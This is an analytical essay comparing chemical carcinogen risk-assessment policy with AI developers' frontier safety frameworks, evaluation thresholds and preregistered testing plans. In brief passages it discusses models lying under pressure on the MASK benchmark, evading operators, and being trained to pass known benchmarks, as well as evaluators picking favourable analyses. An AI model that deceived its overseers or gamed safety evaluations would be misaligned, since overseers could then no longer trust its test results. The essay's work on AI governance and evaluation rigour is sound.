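Biological evidence rules out some dose-response curves but usually leaves several. An assessor may choose among them by asking which mistake would be worse. Wrongly using the one-hit model leads to needless regulatory costs, while wrongly rejecting it leaves people less protected. An assessor who uses the model because underprotection seems worse is deciding how cautious to be. The National Academies committee called such decisions "risk assessment policy".

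The committee listed 25 points that require a judgment when assessors decide whether a chemical causes cancer, and 13 more when they estimate how the risk changes with dose. For example, assessors must decide whether to count benign tumours as evidence of cancer and whether to rely on the most sensitive species they tested. Scientists may make these decisions from experience and believe they are only interpreting the evidence, while a regulator sees the same decisions as choices about caution.

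The committee asked for a distinction between assessment and management to stop assessors from being cautious about the chemicals their agency hoped to restrict and lenient about the ones it hoped to leave alone. It accepted that values would still affect the estimate, since an agency would have a general policy on caution and apply it to every chemical.

The American Industrial Health Council wanted scientists to give their best estimate of the real risk, with no caution built in, and regulators to decide afterwards how careful to be. The National Academies committee replied that guidelines without any policy would have to list every plausible method and recommend none. An assessment might involve 40 choices between methods, and the resulting range of estimates could be too wide to use. Regulators would then pick from the range case by case, which would bring back the original problem.

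This is a good reply to anyone who wants guidelines that contain no choices. It is less effective against someone who wants assessors to use the method most likely to be correct instead of the most cautious one. But for the nitrosamine, a regulator could not tell from the rat data which model was most likely to be correct, and still had to use one.

The committee proposed dividing the work of writing the guidelines. A board of scientists would discard methods that science could not support and describe the merits of the rest. Public officials would then invite comments and choose among the remaining methods, because they were accountable for policy.

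### How firm to make the guidelines

OSHA had already tried very firm guidelines. By 1980 it had completed only seven sets of regulations in nine years, and it complained that it had to argue the same scientific questions again for every chemical. That year it adopted binding rules that settled many of those questions. For example, anyone who wanted OSHA to disregard a chemical because it caused only benign tumours had to produce at least two good lifetime studies in each of two mammal species, among other evidence.

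OSHA's 1980 rules took three years to write, and the record ran to more than 250,000 pages. By 1983 OSHA had not applied them to a single chemical, and its new leaders were reconsidering them. The National Academies committee observed that the rules reflected the policy views of the officials in charge in 1980, and that the planned changes reflected the views of their successors. Writing a choice down in advance prevents people from adjusting it to fit a particular case, but it does not make the choice neutral or permanent.

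The committee preferred guidelines with a default option, a method that assessors must use unless scientific evidence about the particular chemical supports another. It also wanted the guidelines to have a legal status between a regulation and a recommendation. The agency would have to follow them until it formally changed them, but outsiders could still argue that a guideline was wrong in general or did not fit the case. The drawback of this flexibility is that somebody must judge when the evidence is good enough to depart from the default, and wanting a particular answer can influence that judgment too.

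### A finding that would have forced too much

Guidelines do not change the consequences of a finding, and US air pollution law shows how much those consequences can matter. From 1970 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to set limits for hazardous air pollutants that left an "ample margin of safety". Many commentators thought this prevented it from considering costs. Scientists could not identify a safe dose for most carcinogens, so listing one as hazardous might have required the EPA to set its limit at zero. The agency listed eight chemicals in 20 years. The National Research Council says the ambiguity of "ample margin of safety" was one major reason for the slow progress.

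This resembles the pressure that Holden Karnofsky described at Anthropic. At the EPA, the reluctance led to delay, and nothing in the Council's account indicates that anyone lowered an estimate. The case still suggests that a very severe automatic consequence can discourage people from making the finding that triggers it.

Congress changed the law in 1990. It named 189 hazardous chemicals itself and required large factories to install the best available controls, whatever the estimated risk. The EPA would then assess the risk that remained and tighten the limits if necessary.

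An AI framework could copy this by requiring a basic set of safeguards for every frontier model. In the two-bar model from the previous section, the firm would then lose 10 whether or not it declared its system dangerous, so it would have no reason to bias its estimate. But the firm would also pay for safeguards on harmless systems. The approach also works only for safeguards that developers can provide, so it would not have solved Anthropic's problem with state-level attackers.

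### Three later reports

The EPA was the only federal agency to adopt the kind of cancer guidelines that the Red Book recommended, publishing its *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* in 1986. California's health department had published its own guidelines the year before. It announced its methods in advance partly to make clear that nobody was tailoring an assessment to justify a decision.

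By 1994, when the National Research Council reviewed the EPA's methods, much of the argument was about defaults. The EPA's default for low doses was a version of the multistage model, and anyone who wanted to use a different model had to persuade the agency that the evidence supported it. The Council considered defaults essential when information was missing, and thought the debate should be about which defaults to use and when to depart from them.

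It also reported complaints about the defaults without endorsing them. Some critics said that the defaults exaggerated risks, particularly when an assessment combined many defaults. Others said that the EPA had never defined how much evidence it needed to depart from a default, so nobody could meet the standard. This gave scientists little reason to do the research that might have replaced a default with knowledge. A default is supposed to be provisional, but it can easily become permanent if the agency doesn't say what evidence would lead it to change the default.

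Critics also complained that the EPA had turned a conceptual distinction into a division between offices. One office published toxicity figures for each chemical, and other offices used them to make decisions. The Red Book committee had warned against cutting off communication between assessors and decision-makers. *Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by another National Research Council committee, argued that an assessment should start from the decision it is meant to inform, and that the people affected should help frame the questions.

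When the National Research Council published *Science and Decisions* in 2009, some major chemical risk assessments were taking more than ten years. The one for trichloroethylene, an industrial solvent with links to cancer, had begun in the 1980s and was still unfinished. The report found a mismatch between the available science and what regulators needed to know. It kept the Red Book's basic scheme but asked agencies to begin by listing the possible responses to a problem. Assessors would then compare how much each would reduce the risk, and do only as much analysis as the choice required.

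It is unclear how much of the delay came from separating assessment from decisions. The committee also mentioned shortages of money and trained staff, and scientific disputes can last for years under any arrangement. But its advice is still useful, because an agency that knows its options can avoid spending a decade refining a number that would not affect its choice.

The advice also creates a risk that the Red Book was meant to reduce. Assessors who discuss the options at the start will learn which finding would be expensive, and knowing the stakes can bias how people read evidence, as the lawsuit experiment showed. An agency can limit this bias by discussing the options first, then settling its methods, and then looking at the results.

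### What carries over to AI

The argument that risk estimates contain policy choices also applies to tests of AI models. In the hypothetical biology trial, the company had to decide which attackers to consider, whether to count near-misses, and how much a harmless laboratory exercise reveals about making a weapon. None of these questions has a purely scientific answer. A developer can still settle them in advance and use the same answers for all its models, and outsiders can ask whether its evaluators would have made the same choices for a model that nobody planned to sell.

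The advice to start from the options is also useful. The trial used an unprotected model, so it measured what the model could do but could not show whether a classifier would be enough or whether the company should also restrict access. If the company had listed those options first, it might have added a group of volunteers who used the model with the classifier switched on. To plan such a trial, the evaluators need to know which safeguards the company is considering, but not what each one costs.

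The comparison is weaker on evidence. A chemical assessor starts with tumour counts and measured doses. AI evaluators have no record of catastrophes to fit a curve to, and nothing that corresponds to a dose. A 20-point improvement on a laboratory protocol can't be treated as a small amount of a biological attack. The AI equivalent of the 90-fold spread for the nitrosamine is probably larger, but nobody can calculate it.

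AI testing is still immature. The National Academies committee faced a milder version of this problem with harms other than cancer, about which scientists knew less. It doubted that agencies could write complete guidelines for some of these harms, but it thought that agreed methods for handling uncertainty might matter even more where little was known. On this reasoning, immature testing limits how detailed the rules can be, but it strengthens the case for deciding in advance what to assume when results are unclear.

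The Red Book's case against a separate organisation for risk assessment applies less well to AI developers. The committee was writing about public agencies, which did not sell the chemicals they assessed and had to defend their decisions in court. An AI developer assesses its own product and profits from releasing it. The committee would not let scientists review a chemical in which their employer had a substantial interest, and by that standard a developer's employees could not sit on the panel that reviewed its model. The committee's point about communication still holds, because outside assessors also need to know how a developer plans to release a model.

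The other large difference is speed. The EPA issued its final replacement for the 1986 cancer guidelines in 2005, while Anthropic revised its framework four times between February and July 2026. A chemical such as benzene does not change, so a slow assessment of it can remain useful for decades. Developers replace AI models within months, so a year-long review may describe a model that few people still use. The legal status that the committee proposed for guidelines would suit this pace fairly well, because a developer could revise its procedures between models as long as it announced the change and did not alter them during an assessment.

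The Red Book also let an agency act first in an emergency and submit its assessment for review promptly afterwards. The committee meant this exception for agencies that needed to restrict a dangerous chemical quickly. A developer under pressure from competitors might want the same exception, but would be using it to release a model before anyone outside had checked whether it was safe.

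## What published frameworks fix in advance and what they leave to judgment

The Red Book committee wanted regulators to choose their methods before they looked at a particular chemical. AI developers have mostly done only part of this. They describe the dangerous ability in advance, usually in a sentence or two, but they rarely name the test that will detect it or the result that would show a model has it.

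Anthropic's policy is at version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as the latest on 2 December 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is at version 3.1, and Google used the framework's levels in October for its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is at version 2. Meta and xAI, both on METR's list of twelve companies, published their frameworks in 2025 and may have revised them since.

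| | Anthropic 3.4 | OpenAI 2 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Meta (2025) | xAI (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat models | Four, as a minimum | Three areas | Four areas | Listed scenarios | Misuse and loss of control |
| Threshold wording | Prose | Prose | Prose | Prose | Limits on benchmark scores |
| Tests | Not named | Kinds of test | Kinds of test | Kinds of test | Named for some risks |
| Pass mark | None | Set beforehand, but not in the framework | Alert levels, not in the framework | None | Under 1 in 20, or under 1 in 2 |
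| Decision rule | Executives judge the whole case | A committee judges all the evidence | Staff judge all the evidence | Leaders judge all the evidence | Stay under the limit |
| Required safeguards | Keep current protections; the rest are recommendations | Goals for one level; a halt at the next until OpenAI sets standards | Recommended security levels; the rest case by case | Hold back release, or stop development | Whatever keeps scores under the limits |

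All five companies say which harms worry them. Four describe in words the level of ability that would worry them, and rely on people to recognise when a model has reached it.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European law. In it, OpenAI says its tiers for weapons risks quantify what a model can do, but the tiers contain no quantities. The middle biological tier repeats a threshold from the *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word, yet the two documents define severe harm differently. The *Frontier Governance Framework* starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm therefore seems to have had little influence on where it set the capability threshold.

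### What prose can settle

A threshold written in prose can still fix many details in advance. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that can replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Footnotes describe the team as having millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, the experts as numbering perhaps in the hundreds, and the harm as at least comparable to that of COVID-19. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. An evaluator therefore knows which attacker to imagine and what to compare the model with, but must still decide which experiment to run and how closely the model's work must match an expert's.

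Google DeepMind includes expected harm in its threshold. A model reaches the company's main threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on both what the model can do and how many people will try. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every test score but disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold, because one thinks such attackers are rarer. This definition ties the threshold to what people care about, but evaluators can't apply it without first making most of a risk estimate.

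A threshold's wording can also lead evaluators to test for the wrong ability. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks if it removes bottlenecks to scaling them up, "including by automating" operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A critic objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automated their work. The word "including" allows OpenAI to count a model that does this as "High" but doesn't require it to.

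### Tests that inform a judgment

OpenAI explains in more detail than the others how test results lead to a finding. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on it. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have crossed a capability threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as a laboratory trial.

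This means OpenAI sets a pass mark before it has the results. But the finding also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the committee can decide that a model scoring above the mark has not crossed the threshold.

High scores warrant extra checking because, as OpenAI notes in its governance framework, some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, but a high score on them does not prove that the model has it. A model that answers every written virology question might still be unable to help a beginner with a contaminated sample. But if all the scores are low, the committee may conclude that no further work is needed, so the extra checking probably falls mostly on high scores, as it did on bad news in the saliva experiment.

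Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" designed to trigger before a model reaches a dangerous level. If a model triggers one, the company assesses how close the model is to that level. If it judges the model to be still far away and the risk acceptable, it may change the threshold, which is useful when a threshold triggers too early. The company also says it may adjust the thresholds when progress is fast enough to erode its safety margin. But a developer that can change a threshold after a model triggers it has committed itself to little. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls the new version an improvement that still relies on internal judgment.

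Until October 2024, Anthropic specified its evaluations in advance. It said it stopped because predefined tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the real threshold required, and because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. Since then it has relied on a reasoned argument about where a model stands relative to its thresholds. In version 3.4 of its framework, it says that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold, or about which safeguards will be enough. It accepts the drawback that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

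This is a strong argument against writing tests into a policy that has to last a year or more, but a much weaker one against writing down the tests for a single model, which need to stay current for only a few weeks.

### Two reports and one committee

OpenAI also writes a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could happen in the planned release, matches each with safeguards, presents evidence that the safeguards work, and estimates the residual risk. On paper, this is almost the division that the proposal calls for, since the first report covers what the model can do and the Safeguards Report covers how OpenAI will respond.

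The division is less clear in practice. The same committee considers both reports, and the framework does not require it to finish with the first before hearing about the second. The Safeguards Report contains the residual risk estimate alongside the choices that the estimate is supposed to test. OpenAI also wants the committee's recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is sensible advice for choosing safeguards but should not influence risk estimates.

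OpenAI begins work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the formal determination. This relieves some of the pressure to find that the model is below the threshold, because the company has already done part of the work the opposite finding would require by the time the committee votes.

OpenAI modelled the two reports on Anthropic's 2024 policy. Anthropic has since moved to a single Risk Report, which covers a model's abilities, its safeguards, the remaining risk, and whether the benefits justify that risk. A single document gives readers a fuller picture but makes it harder to see which parts of the argument came first.

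### Astra and the missing standard

In 2026, OpenAI's Astra model became a test of the company's safety framework. The framework has a second, higher threshold called "Critical", and as of April 2025 OpenAI had not yet decided which safeguards a Critical model would need. It promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified them, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that threshold.

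On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical abilities in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was still on hold. The two-week pause followed an incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into another company's systems. OpenAI said it would "evolve" its framework.

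OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that the model's safeguards were good enough for release.

The finding rested on benchmark results and expert-led tests. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of writing attacks for known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a new set from 20 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In the expert-led tests, it also broke into a well-defended browser and took full control of a well-defended operating system.

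OpenAI's account contains no decision rule. One version of the Critical threshold requires a model to find and exploit flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and someone had to decide whether these results amounted to "many". OpenAI chose the cautious answer, even though this put it at a considerable disadvantage. This case shows that a company with discretion does not always find less danger.

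The choice of safeguards is harder to check. OpenAI declared the threshold crossed and the safeguards sufficient in the same post, so outsiders can't tell whether it reached the first conclusion before the second. They also had no standard for Critical safeguards that was published before Astra. OpenAI says in its framework that it sets a target for how well each safeguard must work. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, but OpenAI did not say what rate it had required.

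### A precise number for the wrong thing

xAI did publish the rates it needed. Under its 2025 framework, it would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as requests for help with biological weapons. For loss of control, meaning the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, it used a benchmark called MASK. This tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs when a prompt pressures it to lie. xAI's limit was a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2.

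These limits pass the UK government's test for a precise threshold, since nobody could argue that 6% was really less than 5%.

But the first number measures a safeguard, not how much the model knows. A model with a beginner's grasp of biology and one with an expert's could both answer 1 question in 20, but the beginner's answers would be useless to an attacker, while the expert's might be all the attacker needed. If the limit stays fixed while models improve, models with the same score will be increasingly dangerous.

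An attacker can also ask more than once. If every attempt had an independent 1 in 20 chance of success, 14 attempts would give him about an even chance of at least one answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51), and 45 attempts a 90% chance. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses a question once will often refuse it again, but attackers also learn which phrasings work.

The MASK limit measures the risk it is meant to address less directly. A model could lie under pressure almost half the time and pass. Even a model that was honest throughout the benchmark could be capable of evading its operators, because the benchmark doesn't test what the model could do if it tried. A developer can also train a model to do well on a known benchmark without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

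Even a bad number lets critics work out exactly what it permits and object to it, as in the calculation above, whereas it is hard to prove that anyone has misapplied "meaningful assistance". This helps only if the company then replaces the number. Until it does, a model that passes officially counts as an acceptable risk, which may be worse than admitting that nobody has measured the risk. The 15-point mark in the hypothetical biology trial is no more precise than xAI's number, but it is better because the trial measures the step where, according to the threat model, novices fail.

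Few companies have published any numbers. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

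Almost none of the companies had stated in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or specified the abilities at which they would pause development. Written rules on these two points are among those that would restrict discretion most, because without them whoever is making the decision at the time judges both how much risk is too much and when to stop. The grades apply to documents, so a company could test its models carefully and still score badly because it wrote little down. They also predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework and Google DeepMind's version 3.1. Criteria from aviation reward the kind of detail that Anthropic says nobody can yet provide, so a low score doesn't show that a company could have done much better.

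### Where competitors enter

Four of the five companies also let other developers' behaviour affect their conclusions. They do so at different steps, and the choice of step matters a lot for the proposal.

In Meta's 2025 framework, whether a model crossed the most serious threshold depended partly on what competitors offered. A model crossed it if it would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had identified, which it could not do if a rival's model already gave the same help. On a literal reading, only the first developer to reach the dangerous level could cross the threshold, and if two reached it together, neither would. Meta also had a lower threshold for models that gave significant help, at which it would hold back release, so a model that was not unique could still face restrictions.

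OpenAI's biological threshold compares the model with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, so a rival's later release cannot change the comparison. Google DeepMind similarly compares its models with a world without generative AI.

Both companies consider competitors at a later stage. When Google DeepMind assesses residual risk, it may consider whether other public models have the same abilities and weaker safeguards, in which case its own release probably adds little risk. It may also accept less security than it recommends if that level matches what others apply to similar models. For models that could speed up or automate AI research, it does not list other companies' models among the considerations for judging deployment safeguards, but it keeps the security comparison.

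OpenAI explicitly allows itself to lower its safeguard requirements in a capability area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

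The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but OpenAI can still use that developer as its reference point. The Safety Advisory Group could also reach a similar result without invoking the clause or its conditions. When it decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it routinely considers the risk that other companies' models already pose, so it could conclude that modest safeguards are enough because rivals have already made the world riskier.

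Anthropic takes competitors into account at the last step, when it decides whether to proceed. It calls this marginal risk analysis and defines it as arguing that its own systems pose relatively lower risks given the risks other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. Such an argument can require extra disclosures and approvals, and Anthropic must also explain how the comparison affected its risk assessment and what benefits it expects from continuing.

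Competitors can also raise Anthropic's standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better safeguard, and could match it at similar or lower cost, it promises to make a serious effort to do so, but it does not promise to delay a model in the meantime.

### Absolute and marginal risk

A hypothetical example shows why this step matters. Suppose a developer is about to release a model with safeguards. Its assessors estimate a 2 in 1,000 chance that somebody will use the model to cause a catastrophe in the coming year. They also estimate that in 19 of 20 such cases, the attacker would have succeeded anyway with a rival's model. By these estimates, releasing the model raises the world's risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, which is a twentieth of 2 in 1,000.

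The developer's board has resolved not to accept a risk above 1 in 1,000. The absolute risk is twice that limit, and the marginal risk is a tenth of it.

If the assessors report only the marginal figure, the board sees a model well within its limit and approves the release. To get from the first figure to the marginal one, the assessors had to estimate how many attackers would go elsewhere, which is a question of fact. They also had to take the view that harm doesn't count against a release if a rival would have made it possible anyway. That view is about responsibility and belongs to risk acceptance, which is the board's decision. By leaving out the first figure, the assessors make that decision themselves, possibly without the board ever knowing.

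The omission gets worse when every developer makes it. Suppose five developers sell equally capable models, and each model has a 2 in 1,000 chance of being the one an attacker uses. The total risk is about 1 in 100. Each developer can truthfully report that its own model adds only 1 in 10,000, because its customers could switch to the other four. The five reported risks add up to 1 in 2,000, a twentieth of the total, and someone who read all the reports could not tell from them how large the total risk was.

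Anthropic's policy comes closest to preventing this. The company promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. Its Risk Reports must also analyse the absolute risk that remains for each threat model after safeguards. The policy does not require a number, so a reader may learn only that the absolute risk is "low" or "significant", but judgments of both absolute and added risk should at least appear.

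### The case for marginal risk

Marginal risk can still be a sound basis for a decision. Withholding the model in the example prevents a risk of 1 in 10,000, not 2 in 1,000, because most of the attackers would use something else. If the model would also speed up medical research, it seems odd to give up that benefit for a reduction in risk that nobody will get. In 2009, the National Research Council advised comparing how much each possible response would reduce a risk, which means looking at marginal differences.

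The marginal risk can be negative. Suppose a careful developer's monitoring would catch half of the attackers who tried to use its model, and a rival has no monitoring. If the careful developer withdraws its model, the attackers move to the rival's and more of them succeed. A rule based only on absolute risk would require the withdrawal anyway.

The argument is strongest when the alternative is permanent. Once a developer has published a model's weights, people can copy them, and nobody can take them back. A rival's commercial service can still change, because the rival could add safeguards next month or a government could require them. A developer that treats the service's lack of safeguards as fixed may help prolong it, since the rival can cite that developer's service to make the same argument.

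Tests of ability already contain a comparison of this kind. If the comparison group in the biology trial had used a rival's model instead of a search engine, and 48% of them had succeeded, the measured difference would have been 2 points instead of 20, and the same AI system would have fallen far below the 15-point mark. Both trials would have been honest, but the choice of comparison group would have decided the finding before the trial started.

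Comparing each model with the latest rival also lets risk build up unnoticed. If ten developers in turn each release a model that helps novices 2 points more than the best one available, none of these increases comes near 15 points, yet the last model helps 20 points more than a search engine does. OpenAI's 2021 baseline prevents this because every model is measured from the same starting point. A developer could use a fixed baseline like this to determine whether a model crosses the threshold, add a third group of volunteers who use a rival's model, and give both results to the executive who decides whether the risk is acceptable.

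## Evaluation procedures written before the results

A developer could settle most of what the frameworks leave open by writing a testing plan for a single model before it has any results. Scientists call this preregistration. Before collecting any data, they write down their methods and how they will interpret the results, and file the document. Such a plan would guide one evaluation, as the Red Book committee wanted inference guidelines to guide the assessment of a whole series of chemicals.

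### What the plan contains

Imagine that a developer wants to know whether its new model can break into company networks without help from a skilled hacker. Its capability threshold is a model that succeeds against at least 5% of networks of a certain kind. (This is another invented case.)

| Part of the plan | What the developer writes | What it can no longer do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | A criminal gang with money but no skilled hacker, which leaves the model to work alone | Decide that only a weaker attacker matters |
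| Task set | 59 practice networks from an outside contractor | Drop the networks that the model broke into |
| Elicitation effort | Two engineers, three weeks and a fixed computing budget, with separate networks to practise on | Stop while the model is still doing badly |
| Number of attempts | One per network, ten hours each | Start again after a success |
| Scoring | The model succeeds if it retrieves a planted file | Call a clumsy break-in a failure |
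| Ambiguous runs | Rerun once if the software crashes; count any other doubtful run as a success | Discard awkward runs |
| Decision rule | No successes means a rule-out; one or more means no rule-out | Argue that a single success was a fluke |
| Departures | A dated log of every change, with the reason and the result under the original plan | Change the plan without anyone noticing |

The elicitation entry is probably the hardest to write. Better prompts, tools and similar techniques can improve a model's performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, according to *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. Two developers could therefore honestly reach opposite findings about the same model if one spent an afternoon on elicitation and the other spent a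 month.

The plan in the table fixes the engineers' time and budget but not their prompts, because they can't know which prompts will suit a model they have never used. They practise on separate networks because tuning a model on the test itself would overstate its ability. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes the same precaution. The Frontier Model Forum advises matching the effort to that of a realistic attacker. It also notes that outsiders often find better techniques within months of a release, so a developer might leave a margin for this or give its finding an expiry date.

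### Why 59 attempts

If the model's true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An evaluator who sees no successes in *n* attempts can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would produce that result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate she can't rule out is therefore 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
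|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

Twenty failures in a row are limited evidence that a model can't do a task, because a model that succeeds one time in ten would produce them 12% of the time. To rule out a 5% success rate with 95% confidence, the developer needs 59 attempts without a success.

A developer that sees one success in 59 attempts will be tempted to blame a badly built network and start again. If the true success rate is exactly 5%, each series of 59 has about a 5% chance of containing no successes. A developer that runs ten series has a 39% chance of getting at least one with no successes, and could report only that one. The plan therefore has to fix the number of attempts, or at least a rule for when to stop. UK AISI has released a tool, optstop, that continues testing where an estimate is uncertain and stops where it is precise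 enough. A developer could safely commit to a rule like this because it depends on how precise the result is, not on whether the result is favorable.

Strict rules also produce false alarms. A model with a 1% success rate is well below the threshold, but it would fail the 59-attempt test 45% of the time. The developer can reduce false alarms by running more attempts. A plan that allows one success in 93 attempts excludes a 5% rate with the same confidence, and the 1% model would fail it only 24% of the time. But the developer must choose between the two plans before it sees a success.

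This arithmetic doesn't apply to networks unlike the practice ones, and 59 attempts on a single network would show only that this network was hard to break into. A 5% success rate is not a low risk if an attacker can keep trying. The same problem applies to xAI's limit on restricted questions.

### Picking the favourable analysis

An evaluator can make exactly the planned number of attempts and still have a lot of freedom in analysing them. She might have five choices to make, such as how to treat near-misses and whether to count runs that exceeded the time limit. Suppose each choice has an independent 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. The chance that none of them clears it is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so if she tries all five and reports the most favourable result, she clears the model about 67% of the time. In practice the choices overlap because they use the same data, so the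 real figure would probably be lower, though still above 20%.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much such choices can change a result. She tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards an arbitrary number. She varied the model, prompt, question, treatment of outliers and a few other details, which gave 2,430 versions of the experiment. Depending on the version, a researcher could have concluded that the models showed strong anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse of anchoring.

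Some economists have argued that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes it more necessary, because researchers can search through many versions without anyone knowing. I expect this to matter most for automated question sets.

 A trial with 120 volunteers is too expensive to repeat quietly, so most of the freedom there lies in the scoring.

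Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose writing the plan before the model exists. They tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, language models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, and presumably none were. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 14 existing models, registered their plan, and then tested six models released afterwards. Across all 20 models, a combination that produced a false result on one model did not produce one on the next model 74% of the time in this task and 73% of the time in the other. Seven combinations produced false results on the last model before registration, and six of those did not on the first model released after it.

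An AI developer is well placed to do the same because it can file its plan while the model is still in training. But if, as the same result suggests, a prompt that works on one model often fails on the next, a developer that reuses last year's best prompts may underestimate its new model's capabilities. This is a good reason to fix the amount of elicitation effort in the plan and let the engineers find new prompts.

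### What registration did to heart trials

Medicine has much more experience with declaring outcomes in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, in a public database before publishing, which meant declaring the main outcome in advance.

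In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than their main outcome. If they had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

This is suggestive, but a before-and-after comparison can't show that registration caused the fall. All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones were registered, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a shift away from placebos, which researchers used in 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones. But ordinary heart care had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials.

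The trials' main outcomes also changed. Going by Kaplan and Irvin's list, 10 of the 17 early successes were improvements in markers such as blood pressure, weight or the narrowing of an artery, and only 4 of the later trials used such a marker as their main outcome. This doesn't fully explain the drop in successes, because about half of the early trials that counted deaths, strokes or heart attacks also showed a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

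Low success rates are also common in very large trials. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* covers 120 such trials, of which only 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. The heart trials are therefore decent evidence that the freedom to choose an outcome affects results, but they don't reliably show how large the effect is.

The lesson applies to AI in reverse, because drug researchers usually hope to find an effect, while developers testing for a dangerous ability usually hope to find nothing. If registration works the same way in both fields, it should lead developers to report more danger.

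Failing to find a capability is also much easier than finding one, because a careless experiment will often miss it. A developer could register a plan to spend an afternoon on prompting and then make five attempts, follow it exactly, and learn almost nothing about the model. A plan for a capability evaluation therefore needs a minimum standard of effort as well as a fixed method.

### Proposals for AI evaluations

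Since 2025, several groups have proposed something similar for AI. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Developers who follow it state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, how many times they ran each test, what evidence would overturn their conclusion, and whether they registered this in advance.

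Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. No report gave concrete conditions that would overturn its conclusions, and none fully described the elicitation. The developers published these reports before the standard existed, and may have set conditions they didn't disclose. But Reed and colleagues chose these three partly because they were among the most detailed available, so other reports were probably no better.

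In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues describe a step-by-step procedure in which evaluators set their goals, design the tests and file a plan before collecting data, then explain every departure from the plan in the final report. Carro and colleagues also report that UK AISI uses preregistration to speed up its work without losing quality, which is some evidence that the practice can work under tight deadlines. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for more, including a publicly verifiable plan that predates the test and gives the criteria for leaving tasks out.

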